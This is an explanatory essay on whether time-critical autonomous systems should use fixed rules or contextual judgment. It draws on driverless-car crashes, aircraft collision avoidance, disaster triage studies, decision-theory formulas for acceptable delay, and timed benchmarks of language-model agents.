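# Simple rules or contextual judgment for AI systems that must act quickly

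## What is being chosen, and the terms needed

An autonomous system is a machine that acts without waiting for a person's approval. Some of these systems, such as driverless cars and the collision-avoidance equipment on drones, have only seconds to act, and their designers must decide in advance how the machine will choose an action. They can give it a crude rule, such as "brake", or build it to assess each situation. Ambulance crews have faced a similar choice for decades. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a flowchart from 1980s California, sorts disaster casualties into four priority groups. Much of what researchers know about crude rules under time pressure comes from studies of START.

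On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car was driving at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A 9-year-old girl got out of a stopped car and quickly crossed the road, emerging from between two queued vehicles. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car braked, struck her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports Waymo's claims that braking had cut the speed to under 6 mph before contact, and that in the company's computer model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

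Neither account gives the time between the child's appearance and the impact. It was presumably less than two seconds, since a car braking hard from 17 mph on a dry road can stop well within that time. If it had been two seconds, the car could have traveled about 15 meters at that speed, and a hard stop would have needed only 4 or 5. One design would follow a stored rule to brake as hard as possible whenever something is in the path. Another would let the car keep moving for part of the two seconds while it assessed whether the shape was a child or a windblown bag, whether the child was likely to stop or keep running, and whether there was room to steer around her.

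A *fixed rule* is a short procedure that designers set before the event. It maps a few observations to an action and uses no other information. *Contextual judgment* means choosing an action by weighing the features of the particular case. It can be quick, as when an expert recognizes a familiar situation, or slow. *Deliberation* is slow contextual judgment, in which the decider takes noticeable time to work through options or consequences before acting.

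A *cue* is one observable feature used in a decision, such as whether a casualty can walk. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, describe a rule that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk using at most three yes-or-no cues. One cue is whether the patient is older than 62.5 years, so the rule does not distinguish a patient of 63 from one of 90. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, argue that only testing can show how well shortcuts that ignore information in this way work in an uncertain world.

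Cues also limit rules in practice, because a designer can only write down a cue that someone can name. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Interviewers had to draw out the cues by taking them through specific incidents, and some of those cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

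A fixed rule, as defined here, need not be cautious. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 followed a fixed rule called action suppression, which engineers had added to prevent extreme maneuvers after false alarms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the rule delayed any planned braking for a full second while the car alerted its human safety driver and handed over control. The driver began braking after the impact.

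A system's *intended conditions* are the situations, populations and inputs for which designers built and tested it. Engineers call the equivalent for driving systems the operational design domain, and ACT Research's *What is operational design domain* quotes the standard definition. A *fallback action*, such as stopping, is what a system does when time runs out or its normal decision process fails. Under the international definition in Connected Automated Driving's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), a car needs a fallback when it has left its design domain or when something that matters to the driving has broken. That definition doesn't include running out of time, which a system that deliberates also needs as a trigger.

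The best fallback depends on where the machine is. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might halt on the spot. Even when the fallback is to stop, somebody has to choose how and where for each setting.

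In the Santa Monica case, the US road safety regulator is less interested in the braking than in what came before it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the regulator is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. A rule based only on the posted limit would have allowed 25 mph there. Deciding whether 17 mph was slow enough takes contextual judgment, and the car had many seconds to make that judgment before anyone ran into the road. The outcome depended partly on the two-second choice and partly on earlier choices that were less urgent.

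### Four contrasts that people run together

People arguing about rules and judgment often treat four questions as one: whether the procedure is simple or complex, whether it is fast or slow, whether someone set it in advance or the decider works it out on the spot, and whether a machine or a human carries it out. Actual systems mix these properties fairly freely, though people usually contrast a simple, fast, preset rule in a machine with a complex, slow, improvised human decision.

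Aircraft collision avoidance is a clear example of a policy that is both complex and fast. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS X, the successor to the equipment that large airliners must now carry. Before the flight, designers compute a table that gives a score to every available maneuver in each situation it covers. In the air, the equipment looks up the current situation and selects the maneuver with the best score, which takes very little computation. ACAS-Xu, the version for drones, uses seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advisory. For a horizontal conflict, it returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026).

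ACAS X falls between a fixed rule, in the sense used here, and contextual judgment on the spot. Its table is too large to count as a short rule, but all the weighing was done on the ground beforehand. It shows that having no time to think is a weaker argument for a crude rule than it looks, provided that somebody could do the thinking earlier. Preset rules can also become long and complicated. The older airliner system, TCAS, consists of many hand-written if-then statements, and Katz and colleagues report that changing any of them can affect the collision risk and the rate of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

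Judgment can also be quick. *Intuitive versus Algorithmic Triage* (Hart, Nammour and colleagues, 2018) compared START, a rule-based flowchart, with experienced responders' overall first impressions in a staged active-shooter exercise. The first impressions took 72 seconds on average. The flowchart took 107, because its users had to stop and take exact measurements. Kahneman and Klein describe something similar among commanders of firefighting companies, who usually drew a single plausible option from memory and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. They considered another option only if they could not easily fix the first.

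Rules also differ a good deal in how long they take to apply, so choosing to use a rule doesn't settle how quickly a system will act. In a simulated major incident in Britain, responders needed 10.2 seconds per casualty with a short triage rule and 40.5 seconds with a fuller one, according to *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (2026).

START is a fixed rule that people apply, including paramedics, physicians and nurses in the studies that *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* reviews. Machines, meanwhile, now exercise contextual judgment at more than one speed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with a rapid component that fuses sensor data and a slower one, a vision-language model, that interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle ahead, the slower component can supply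 a reason to turn around even if the lanes beside the vehicle are physically clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such vision-language models "too slow for real-time control", so the company leaves instantaneous control to the rapid component. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) similarly distinguishes two types of agent built on language models: reactive agents, whose reasoning is tightly limited, and planning agents, which may reason at length.

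### Three meanings of "harm-minimizing"

Designers on both sides of the argument say they want the action that minimizes harm, but the phrase has at least three meanings. It can mean the least *expected* harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. It can mean the least *worst-case* harm, judged only by the worst outcome each action could lead to. In loose talk, it often means the action that looks most cautious, which in a vehicle is nearly always stopping.

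For example, a driverless car is on a highway with a truck close behind it and a box in the lane ahead. Such a box is empty in 95 cases out of 100 and a solid crate in the other 5. The harm scores below are invented.

| Action | Harm if the box is empty (95%) | Harm if it is a solid crate (5%) | Expected harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off and stay in lane | 0 | 60 | 3.0 | 60 |
| Pull onto the shoulder | 6 | 10 | 6.2 | 10 |
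| Emergency stop in lane | 15 | 20 | 15.25 | 20 |

Easing off has the least expected harm, and pulling onto the shoulder has the least worst-case harm. The emergency stop does worse than the shoulder in both columns, because the truck may hit the car whatever is in the box. The shoulder is therefore better than the emergency stop whatever the probabilities, even though stopping looks the most careful. The choice between easing off and the shoulder does depend on the probabilities. Once the chance of a solid crate passes about 11%, the shoulder also has the lower expected harm, so a designer who trusts the 5% estimate and one who doesn't could reasonably build cars that act differently.

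The same divergence occurs in real systems. With one intruding aircraft, ACAS X picks the maneuver with the lowest expected cost. With several, as Katz and colleagues explain, it combines expected values with worst-case reasoning: it scores each maneuver by its expected result against whichever intruder makes that result worst, and picks the maneuver with the best score. In some situations, the computed policy's best action is to issue no advisory. For instance, if the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to wait until it is clear which of the two will end up higher, although waiting would look negligent to a passenger.

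Regulators find it hard to write rules about stops that look cautious. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The drafting papers that GlobalAutoRegs catalogues list several ways a fallback can end, including a stop in lane and a stop on the shoulder. Under the draft, a stop completed in an unsafe place would have counted as a success. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft did not require a report of such a stop, in a proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

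### Counting the errors

Evaluating a rule or a decision-maker requires counting two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose a triage rule sorts 100 casualties, 20 of whom need urgent treatment. The rule can miss some of those 20, or it can wrongly mark some of the other 80 as urgent.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule gives "urgent" | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Rule gives "not urgent" | 4 | 68 | 72 |
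| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of urgent cases that the rule flags as urgent, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-urgent cases that it does not flag, here 68 of 80, or 85%. The 4 urgent patients the rule missed are cases of *under-triage*, which means assigning a lower priority than the patient's condition warrants. The 12 false alarms are cases of *over-triage*, which means assigning a higher priority than warranted. For a car, the columns of the same table would be real obstacles and harmless shadows, and needless braking would be over-triage.

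Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this table. The rule above gets 84 of 100 cases right, but a rule that called nobody urgent would get 80 right and leave all 20 urgent patients waiting. Over-triage percentages also need care, because researchers divide by different totals. The 12 false alarms are 15% of the 80 non-urgent patients but 43% of the 28 patients the rule marked urgent.

Medicine treats the two errors unequally. *The Use of the Shock Index to Classify Patients* uses sensitivity as its main measure, on the grounds that missing a critically unwell patient has a greater clinical impact than a false alarm. Too many false alarms can still overwhelm the receiving hospitals, according to *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* gives the usual targets in routine practice as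 under-triage below 5% and over-triage below 35%. The invented rule misses the under-triage target by a wide margin.

All of these figures depend on the *reference standard*, the measure of the true condition against which researchers score the answers. *Calculating trauma triage precision* applied several definitions of "major trauma" to the same triage decisions for roughly 1,400 patients. Over-triage was 57.5% under a broad definition that covered 46% of the patients, and 89.4% under a narrow one that covered 9.5%. The reference standard can be even harder to establish for a machine, because scoring an emergency action often means estimating what would have happened otherwise. Waymo's figure of 14 mph for an attentive human driver is such an estimate, from the company's own model.

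Some of the evidence on the choice between rules and judgment comes from research on heuristics and from validation studies of disaster triage. This evidence applies only indirectly to autonomous systems because it mostly concerns human decisions or rules written for people to apply. Timed tests of language models, such as *Realtime-Bench* (2026), are more relevant because a machine makes the choices, but the tasks are simulated. The accidents and successes of automated machines are the most relevant, though each case has its own circumstances and some of the figures come from the manufacturer.

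## How much delay a decision can bear

A machine that deliberates acts later but has a better chance of doing the right thing. To tell whether the delay is worthwhile, its designer has to estimate how the value of the right action changes as time passes.

### Deadlines, decay and queues

With a hard deadline, an action is worth the same at any moment before a known time and nothing after it, so thinking until then doesn't reduce the action's value. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proves that the best design in this case runs the single most accurate procedure that can finish in time.

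The deadline for deciding comes well before the accident. Suppose again that the Waymo car in Santa Monica had two seconds, or 15 meters, and needed 5 meters to stop. It could have traveled the first 10 meters without braking, which takes about 1.3 seconds at 17 mph. If it had braked a tenth of a second later than that, it would have hit the child at nearly 7 mph, and if it had braked three tenths of a second later, at more than 11 mph.

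In other cases the value starts falling at once, as with a bleeding patient. Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, asked trauma experts how the chance of survival falls with delay for each class of injury. They used the answers in an experimental system to help non-experts decide which casualties to transport first. The system estimates the probability of each possible condition and computes the *expected cost of delayed action*, which is the value of the best action now minus that of the best action available later.

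The harm from delay can be much greater or smaller than the seriousness of a case suggests. In one example, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely had a severe and permanent brain injury, which hurrying does little to help. But the case was urgent because there was also a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, and a patient with that condition benefits from immediate transport.

Often nobody knows when a deadline will arrive. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 10 seconds away, the machine should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.21 on average, less than the 5-second procedure's 0.25.

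When cases arrive in a queue, time spent on one also delays every case behind it. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a mail-sorting machine that reads handwritten addresses. The machine jams if it has neither routed nor rejected a letter by the time the next one arrives.

### The break-even delay

Suppose the right action is worth 1 if the machine takes it immediately, and its value then decays at a constant rate λ (lambda), so that after T seconds it is worth e^(−λT). If λ is 0.1 per second, the action loses a little under 10% of its remaining value each second. A wrong action is worth nothing.

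A fixed rule acts immediately and is right with probability pR. Deliberation takes T seconds and is right with probability pD. On average the rule is worth pR and deliberation is worth pD × e^(−λT), so deliberation is better when

pD × e^(−λT) > pR

Dividing by pD, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

T < ln(pD / pR) / λ

If the rule is right 80% of the time, deliberation is right 95% of the time and λ is 0.1 per second, the limit is ln(0.95 / 0.80) / 0.1, or about 1.7 seconds. A system that needs 2 seconds to reach 95% accuracy should use the rule. If the rule also takes time, T is the extra time deliberation needs.

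Dividing the percentage improvement in accuracy by the percentage of value lost per second gives a rough estimate of the longest acceptable delay. Here that is 19 divided by 10, or 1.9 seconds, which is slightly too high.

Better deliberation does little to extend the limit, which would be only 2.2 seconds even for a machine that was always right after thinking. Lowering λ extends it much more. At 0.01 per second, the original machine could think for 17 seconds. The formula also covers an unknown deadline that has the same chance of arriving in every second. In that case, e^(−λT) is the probability that the deadline has not yet arrived.

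So far a wrong action has counted as no worse than a missed opportunity, but a needless swerve can injure someone. Suppose a wrong action is worth −1 and a prompt right action is worth 1. The rule is then worth 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60, and deliberation is worth 0.95 × e^(−λT) − 0.05. Deliberation is better as long as e^(−λT) is above 0.65 / 0.95, so the limit on delay rises to about 3.8 seconds.

Waiting reduces the value of a right action but does nothing to the harm from a wrong one. The rule makes mistakes four times as often, so a higher cost of mistakes hurts it more. With the same accuracies and the same λ, the limit rises quickly:

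| Harm from a wrong action | Longest worthwhile deliberation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 seconds |
| 1 | 3.8 seconds |
| 2 | 6.4 seconds |
| 4 | 15.6 seconds |

The rule's expected value is zero when the harm is 4. If the harm is greater than 4, the machine would do better to let the opportunity pass than to follow the rule.

Uber's engineers had this kind of reason for the one-second delay that preceded the fatal crash in Tempe, since an extreme maneuver after a false alarm is dangerous. But braking for a pedestrian in the car's path loses far more than 10% of its value if it starts a second late. The calculation also assumes that the harm from a mistake stays constant. If a late swerve is more dangerous than an early one, the longest acceptable delay is shorter.

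A machine can sometimes gain more time to decide. Horvitz and Seiver analyze an ambulance crew's choice between treating a patient at the scene and leaving for the hospital immediately. They model first aid as subtracting some minutes from the injury's progress and adding the minutes it takes to give, so it is worth giving if it subtracts more than it adds. A car makes a similar trade when it slows down while identifying what is ahead.

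### An example with a queue

Suppose one responder sorts a line of casualties, and each casualty's treatment begins as soon as the responder finishes assessing them. A quick rule takes 10 seconds per casualty and is right 80% of the time. A fuller assessment takes 40 seconds and is right 95% of the time. The times are close to those from the British triage simulation, but the accuracies are invented. The value of correct treatment decays at 0.0005 per second, so it halves in about 23 minutes.

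For a single casualty, the formula allows almost six minutes of extra thought, so the 30 extra seconds hardly matter. In a line of 30, however, spending those seconds on the first casualty also delays the other 29. The table shows the total expected value for the whole line, where one casualty treated correctly and immediately counts as 1.

| Casualties in line | Quick rule | Fuller assessment |
|---|---|---|
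| 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| 23 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 30 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 40.7 |

The two methods break even at 23 casualties. Neither the accuracy of the methods nor the condition of any patient has changed. A designer who tests the methods on one case at a time would choose the fuller assessment, which would be a very poor choice for a large disaster.

The example probably overstates the harm of sorting slowly. If the casualties must wait for ambulances or surgeons anyway, some of the extra sorting time doesn't delay their treatment. Slow sorting does much harm only where sorting is the bottleneck.

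### The value of computation

The break-even formula treats deliberation as a single block of time, but a machine that can stop partway can decide whether each further bit of thinking is worth it. The usual tool for this is the value of computation, an idea from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) restates it, the value of a computation is the expected increase in the agent's eventual utility minus a penalty for the resources it uses, usually time or energy. A computation that cannot change the action therefore has no benefit, even if it improves the machine's understanding of the situation.

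*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, a medical system that decided while it ran how long to compute before acting. Protos had to choose between two treatments, and the better one depended on whether the probability that a patient had a given condition was above or below a threshold. It started with a wide range for that probability and narrowed the range as it computed. In each cycle, it estimated whether another increment of computing would be worth the delay. It acted when more computing was not worth the delay, or when the whole range lay on one side of the threshold, since more computing could not then change the choice.

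One test case was a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused by either heart failure or fluid loss. Treating heart failure removes fluid, treating fluid loss adds it, and the wrong treatment can kill. With a decay rate of 0.001 per second for treating heart failure, Protos computed for 115 seconds before recommending that treatment. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which raised the rate to 0.008. Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before its range had cleared the threshold.

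To get decay rates, someone has to put numbers on the harm of delay. Horvitz and Rutledge asked a physician to imagine a treatment that would either cure the patient instantly or cause instant, painless death. The physician then estimated what probability of death would make it just as good as ordinary treatment after a given delay. The rise in that probability from one moment to the next is the added harm of waiting, measured in *micromorts*, or one-in-a-million chances of death. The physician was Rutledge himself, and the cases were simplified and involved no real patients, so Protos shows how the method works but not whether it saves lives.

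Faster decay could also make the system compute for longer, because the threshold for using a treatment moves as the treatment loses value, and sometimes it moved along with the range and stayed inside it. In some cases a small change in the assumed decay rate, λ, changed the recommended treatment. If a designer has only a rough estimate of λ, it is worth trying several values before trusting the answer.

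Another difficulty is that Protos mostly looked one step ahead. One more second of thought may appear worthless even when five more would reveal a better option. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that this single-step assumption does not hold in general. Crude estimates of when to stop can still be useful. Their program for the board game Othello used the assumption and soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

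### Anytime algorithms

Stopping early helps only if the machine has an answer to act on. An *anytime algorithm* produces a usable answer early and improves it for as long as it runs. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys their use in problems where computing the best answer would take too long or cost too much.

The designer describes such an algorithm by its *performance profile*, the expected quality of its answer at each moment. Suppose the algorithm begins with the fixed rule's answer, which is right 80% of the time, and improves toward 95%, closing about 63% of the remaining gap each second. With λ at 0.1 and no extra harm from mistakes, the machine should continue while its accuracy is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the value of acting is shrinking. It should therefore stop after about 0.55 seconds, when accuracy has reached 86% and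 the expected value is 0.817, slightly above the 0.80 for acting at once. By 1.7 seconds, the limit given by the earlier formula, accuracy is up to 92%, but the expected value has dropped to 0.78, which is worse than acting at once.

Some algorithms must be given their running time in advance, and return nothing useful if interrupted before it ends. Russell and Subramanian describe a way to make these algorithms interruptible. The machine runs the algorithm with a time limit of 1 second, then again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Each run starts from scratch, so the machine may need to be four times as fast to match one designed for the actual deadline. That could be acceptable when nobody can predict the deadline.

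Real algorithms don't always improve their answers smoothly. A route planner may have no route for a while and then suddenly find a good one. When progress is this uncertain, the machine can check the quality of its current answer as it runs, but checking takes time too. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) developed a method for deciding when to stop that accounts for the time spent checking.

### Deciding whether to think also takes time

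An old objection to all of this is that choosing how to make a decision is itself a decision, which also has to be made in some way. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), points out that people do stop somewhere in daily life, and that the philosophical problem is to explain what makes stopping rational. For a machine with two seconds to act, the problem is practical, because spending one of them estimating whether to think may use up most of the benefit of thinking.

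Russell and Subramanian accept the objection for a machine that tries to find the ideal amount of thinking for each decision, because finding it is often harder than the original problem. They propose optimizing the program instead of the individual decision. Before the machine is switched on, the designer looks for the program that does best on average, given the machine's speed and the situations it will meet. In the break-even example, the designer would calculate the 1.7 seconds beforehand and store it. If λ varies, the designer can store a short table of limits for different speeds and distances. The machine then only has to look up a limit and compare it with a clock.

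Setting a time limit in advance only moves the regress, since the designer must still decide how long to spend on the design. But the designer has months, the result will serve for thousands of decisions, and a week of extra analysis doesn't make any car brake later. The regress may remain a puzzle for philosophers, but it is not a good reason to avoid setting a time limit.

Choosing a simple rule doesn't avoid the regress either. Gigerenzer, Todd and their colleagues had raised this objection to optimizing under constraints, because someone must decide how much information to consider. In a commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's program, the psychologist Aidan Feeney replied that simple heuristics can, in certain cases, also lead to an endless series of decisions about how to decide. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping the regress at some level by settling for whatever is good enough.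 *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a good enough result. For a machine, that assurance has to come from testing.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* also argues for judging a procedure separately from the actions it produces. A sensible procedure will sometimes produce a bad action, and the action is still bad. For example, a car that stopped computing too early before an accident may still have had a well-chosen time limit. To find out, a reviewer has to look at the estimates behind the limit and the other cases it covered.

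### What happens when time runs out

The break-even formula assumes that deliberation finishes. Often it doesn't, and then the result depends on what the machine has worked out so far. Payne, Bettman and Johnson simulated such interrupted decisions in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), a technical report that became a well-known journal article in 1988. Their program chose among 2, 5 or 8 options, each scored on 2, 5 or 8 attributes, some of which mattered more than others. It tried ten strategies on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions.

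The fullest strategy multiplied every score by the importance of its attribute, added up the results for each option and picked the highest total. The simpler ones skipped some of this:

- The *lexicographic* rule picked the option with the best score on the most important attribute.
- *Elimination by aspects* took the attributes in order of importance and dropped every option that fell below a cutoff, until one was left.
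- *Equal weights* added up the scores and ignored importance.
- *Satisficing* took the first option that passed a cutoff on every attribute.

The other strategies included pairwise comparisons, combinations of the above and a random choice.

Payne and colleagues measured time in elementary operations, such as reading a score or comparing two scores. Full weighing needed 28 operations on average for the smallest problems and 400 for the largest, while the lexicographic rule needed about 21 and 173. The time limits were 150, 100 and 50 operations. If time ran out, full weighing returned the best option it had scored so far. The lexicographic rule, elimination and satisficing chose at random among the options they had not yet ruled out.

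The table gives accuracy on a scale where a random choice scores 0 and full weighing with unlimited time scores 100. Each figure is an average over the four kinds of problem simulated. The problems differed in how much their attributes varied in importance and in whether some options were worse than another in every respect.

| Strategy | 150 operations | 100 operations | 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
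| Full weighing | 91 | 80 | 23 |
| Elimination, then full weighing | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Lexicographic | 80 | 79 | 54 |
| Elimination by aspects | 69 | 67 | 56 |
| Equal weights | 55 | 52 | 43 |
| Satisficing | 20 | 19 | 16 |

Full weighing had the highest average score of these strategies when 150 operations were allowed, but it was far behind most of them at 50, the tightest limit. At that limit it scored between 12 and 28, depending on the kind of problem, while elimination by aspects scored between 48 and 65. Elimination scored highest in three of the four kinds of problem. In the fourth, where the attributes were about equally important and some options were plainly inferior, equal weights scored highest, with 72.

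When one attribute mattered much more than the others, the lexicographic rule overtook full weighing at a looser time limit than the averages suggest. At the 100-operation limit, the rule scored 90 and full weighing scored 80 or 82. A designer who knows that one cue dominates can switch to the simple rule well before time gets very short.

The scores for satisficing show that simplicity alone wasn't enough. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure, a decision-maker should quickly process at least some information about every option. Full weighing instead finishes each option before starting the next. With 8 options and 8 attributes, it needs about 50 operations per option, so at the tightest limit it has evaluated only about one of the eight. Much of its collapse therefore comes from the order in which it works. A version that first scored every option on the most important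 attribute and then refined the totals would presumably hold up much better, and it would be close to an anytime algorithm.

The scoring also favors full weighing, because Payne and colleagues defined the correct choice as the one full weighing produces with unlimited time. A simple rule could at best tie, so the simulation can't show whether simple rules sometimes predict the real world better than complicated ones. The simulation also assumes that every operation takes the same time, which would not be true on real hardware.

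In the same report, people made similar choices between gambles, either with no time limit or within 15 seconds. In earlier pilot studies, people without a limit had taken about 50 seconds on average. On the scale above, the people with 15 seconds scored 33 in the first half of the session. In the second half they scored 63, about the same as the people with no limit. They apparently needed practice to find a way of choosing that suited the limit.

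A later study, *When time is money* (1996), replaced the cutoff with a payoff that shrank as time passed, which is closer to the steady decay in the break-even formula. The lexicographic rule did very well in its simulations. In its experiments, people facing a shrinking payoff earned less when their goal was accuracy than when it was saving effort.

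## Whether more reasoning helps a language model that is being timed

A language model reasons by writing working text before it answers. It produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so more reasoning takes longer. Many models have a *reasoning effort* setting that controls how much working text they write. This makes them convenient for testing the break-even formula, because an experimenter can change the amount of deliberation and keep everything else the same.

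A model that fails a timed test may have been too slow or may have been unable to do the task at all. To tell which, the experimenter should run the same task at low and high reasoning effort, both with the world paused while the model reasons and with the world moving. Comparing the two paused runs shows how much extra reasoning improves the decision, and comparing the two moving runs shows whether that improvement outweighs the delay.

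### Fifty tasks and three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* applies this design to 50 tasks that keep changing while the model works. Thirty are web tasks, such as winning a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and twenty are games, such as steering a snake until it has eaten five apples. The model gets one screenshot per second and replies with a mouse or keyboard action. If the reply contains no valid action, the test software waits instead.

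The benchmark has three clocks. The *wall clock* lets the task run in real time, so a slow server hurts a model's performance as much as long reasoning does. The *paused clock* freezes the task until the model has replied. The *token clock* moves the task forward one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, roughly a normal writing speed, so reasoning uses up task time but differences in hardware have no effect.

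Twelve models ran on the wall clock, and six of them ran on all three clocks at both levels of effort. With the task paused, all six did better at high effort. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them: Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google and Kimi-K3 from Moonshot AI. The wall-clock figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Paused, low effort | Paused, high effort | Token clock, low effort | Token clock, high effort | Wall clock, low effort | Wall clock, high effort |
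|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62 | 70 | 44 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 | 70 | 54 | 34 | 27 | 25 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | over 60 | 24 | 36 | 13 | 7 |

Extra reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's score by eight points when the reasoning took no time, but lowered it by fourteen when each token took time. Under the same token-based timing, extra reasoning raised Kimi-K3's score from 24% to 36%. When the clock measured real time instead, high effort halved Kimi-K3's success rate, as its average time per decision rose from 5.0 to 7.2 seconds.

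The paused and token-clock figures appear to come from one run per setting, and each task is worth two points. The wall-clock figures come from three runs per setting, and a model's score at the same effort sometimes varied by 10 or 12 points between runs. Kimi-K3's gain of 12 points on the token clock could therefore be chance. The falls of 14 points for Claude Opus 5 and 20 for Gemini 3.8 Flash are harder to attribute to chance.

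The repeated wall-clock runs are firmer evidence. Of the nine models in those runs with an adjustable effort setting, six scored about 3 to 7 points lower at high effort. The other three gained 1.3 points or less.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best real-time score, 44%, in its best run at either level of effort. It averaged 42.7% at high effort and 42.0% at low, so more reasoning hardly changed how often it succeeded. More reasoning did make it more consistent, as it completed 36% of the tasks in all three attempts at high effort, against 30% at low. High effort added only about 0.65 seconds to each decision, much less than it added for Kimi-K3, so the same setting can cause quite different delays in different models.

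Hardware speed also matters a good deal. In another experiment at low effort, the token clock allowed 32, 64 or 128 tokens per second. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 24% of tasks at 64 tokens per second and in 58% at 128, nearly its paused score of 60%. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30% at the slowest rate to 56% at the fastest. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 54% and 58%, presumably because it writes little at low effort. A designer who finds that reasoning doesn't help on today's hardware should repeat the test when the hardware changes.

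Being fast did not ensure success. The fastest model, Jev 1.13, picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing free text, and took 0.47 seconds per decision. It succeeded in 12% of tasks on average, and in 8% on all three attempts. Jev can't process screenshots and attempted only the 30 web tasks, but its percentages appear to be out of all 50. Out of 30, they would be 20% and about 13%. GPT-6 Astra at high effort took about eight times as long per decision and completed 52% of the web tasks.

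The experimenters also had an AI judge read the record of each failed wall-clock attempt and pick one main cause. In 19% of the 2,326 failures the judge could classify, the model kept reasoning past the moment it needed to act. In the board game Gomoku, for instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had 10 seconds per move, then kept rechecking coordinates and replied after 12.5 seconds. In another 13%, the model acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted, and in 9% it missed a change on the screen. Most of the rest had ordinary causes, such as clicking in the wrong place or not finishing.

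Three of the models, including Jev, have no effort setting. Only 0.7% of their failures came from thinking too long, but 26% came from misjudging whether to act. For the other models, misjudging whether to act accounted for 13% of failures at low effort and 10% at high effort. Less thinking seems to replace one kind of timing error with another. These shares are rough, because the judge was GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, and many failures probably had more than one cause.

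For comparison, 27 people recruited online tried the same tasks, with five attempts at each. They succeeded in 72% of the games, compared with 32% for the best model, but in only 7% of the web tasks. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. The web tasks come with detailed, unfamiliar rules, which the models absorbed much faster than people did. Over all 50 tasks, people would score about 33%, some way below GPT-6 Astra. The time limits therefore don't favor people in general, but the games show that people can meet deadlines that current models miss.

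### Reacting, planning and doing both

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* separates the effect of time pressure from that of difficulty. Its test environment, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, has three games:

- In *Freeway*, the player crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it.
- In *Snake*, apples appear and disappear, and a snake that always heads for the nearest one can trap itself.
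- In *Overcooked*, the player makes soup with a partner who follows a separate script.

The game advances one step after a set number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen a move. If the agent hasn't, the game applies a default action, which is to keep going in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and to stand still in Overcooked. The default isn't always safe, since a snake that keeps going will eventually hit a wall.

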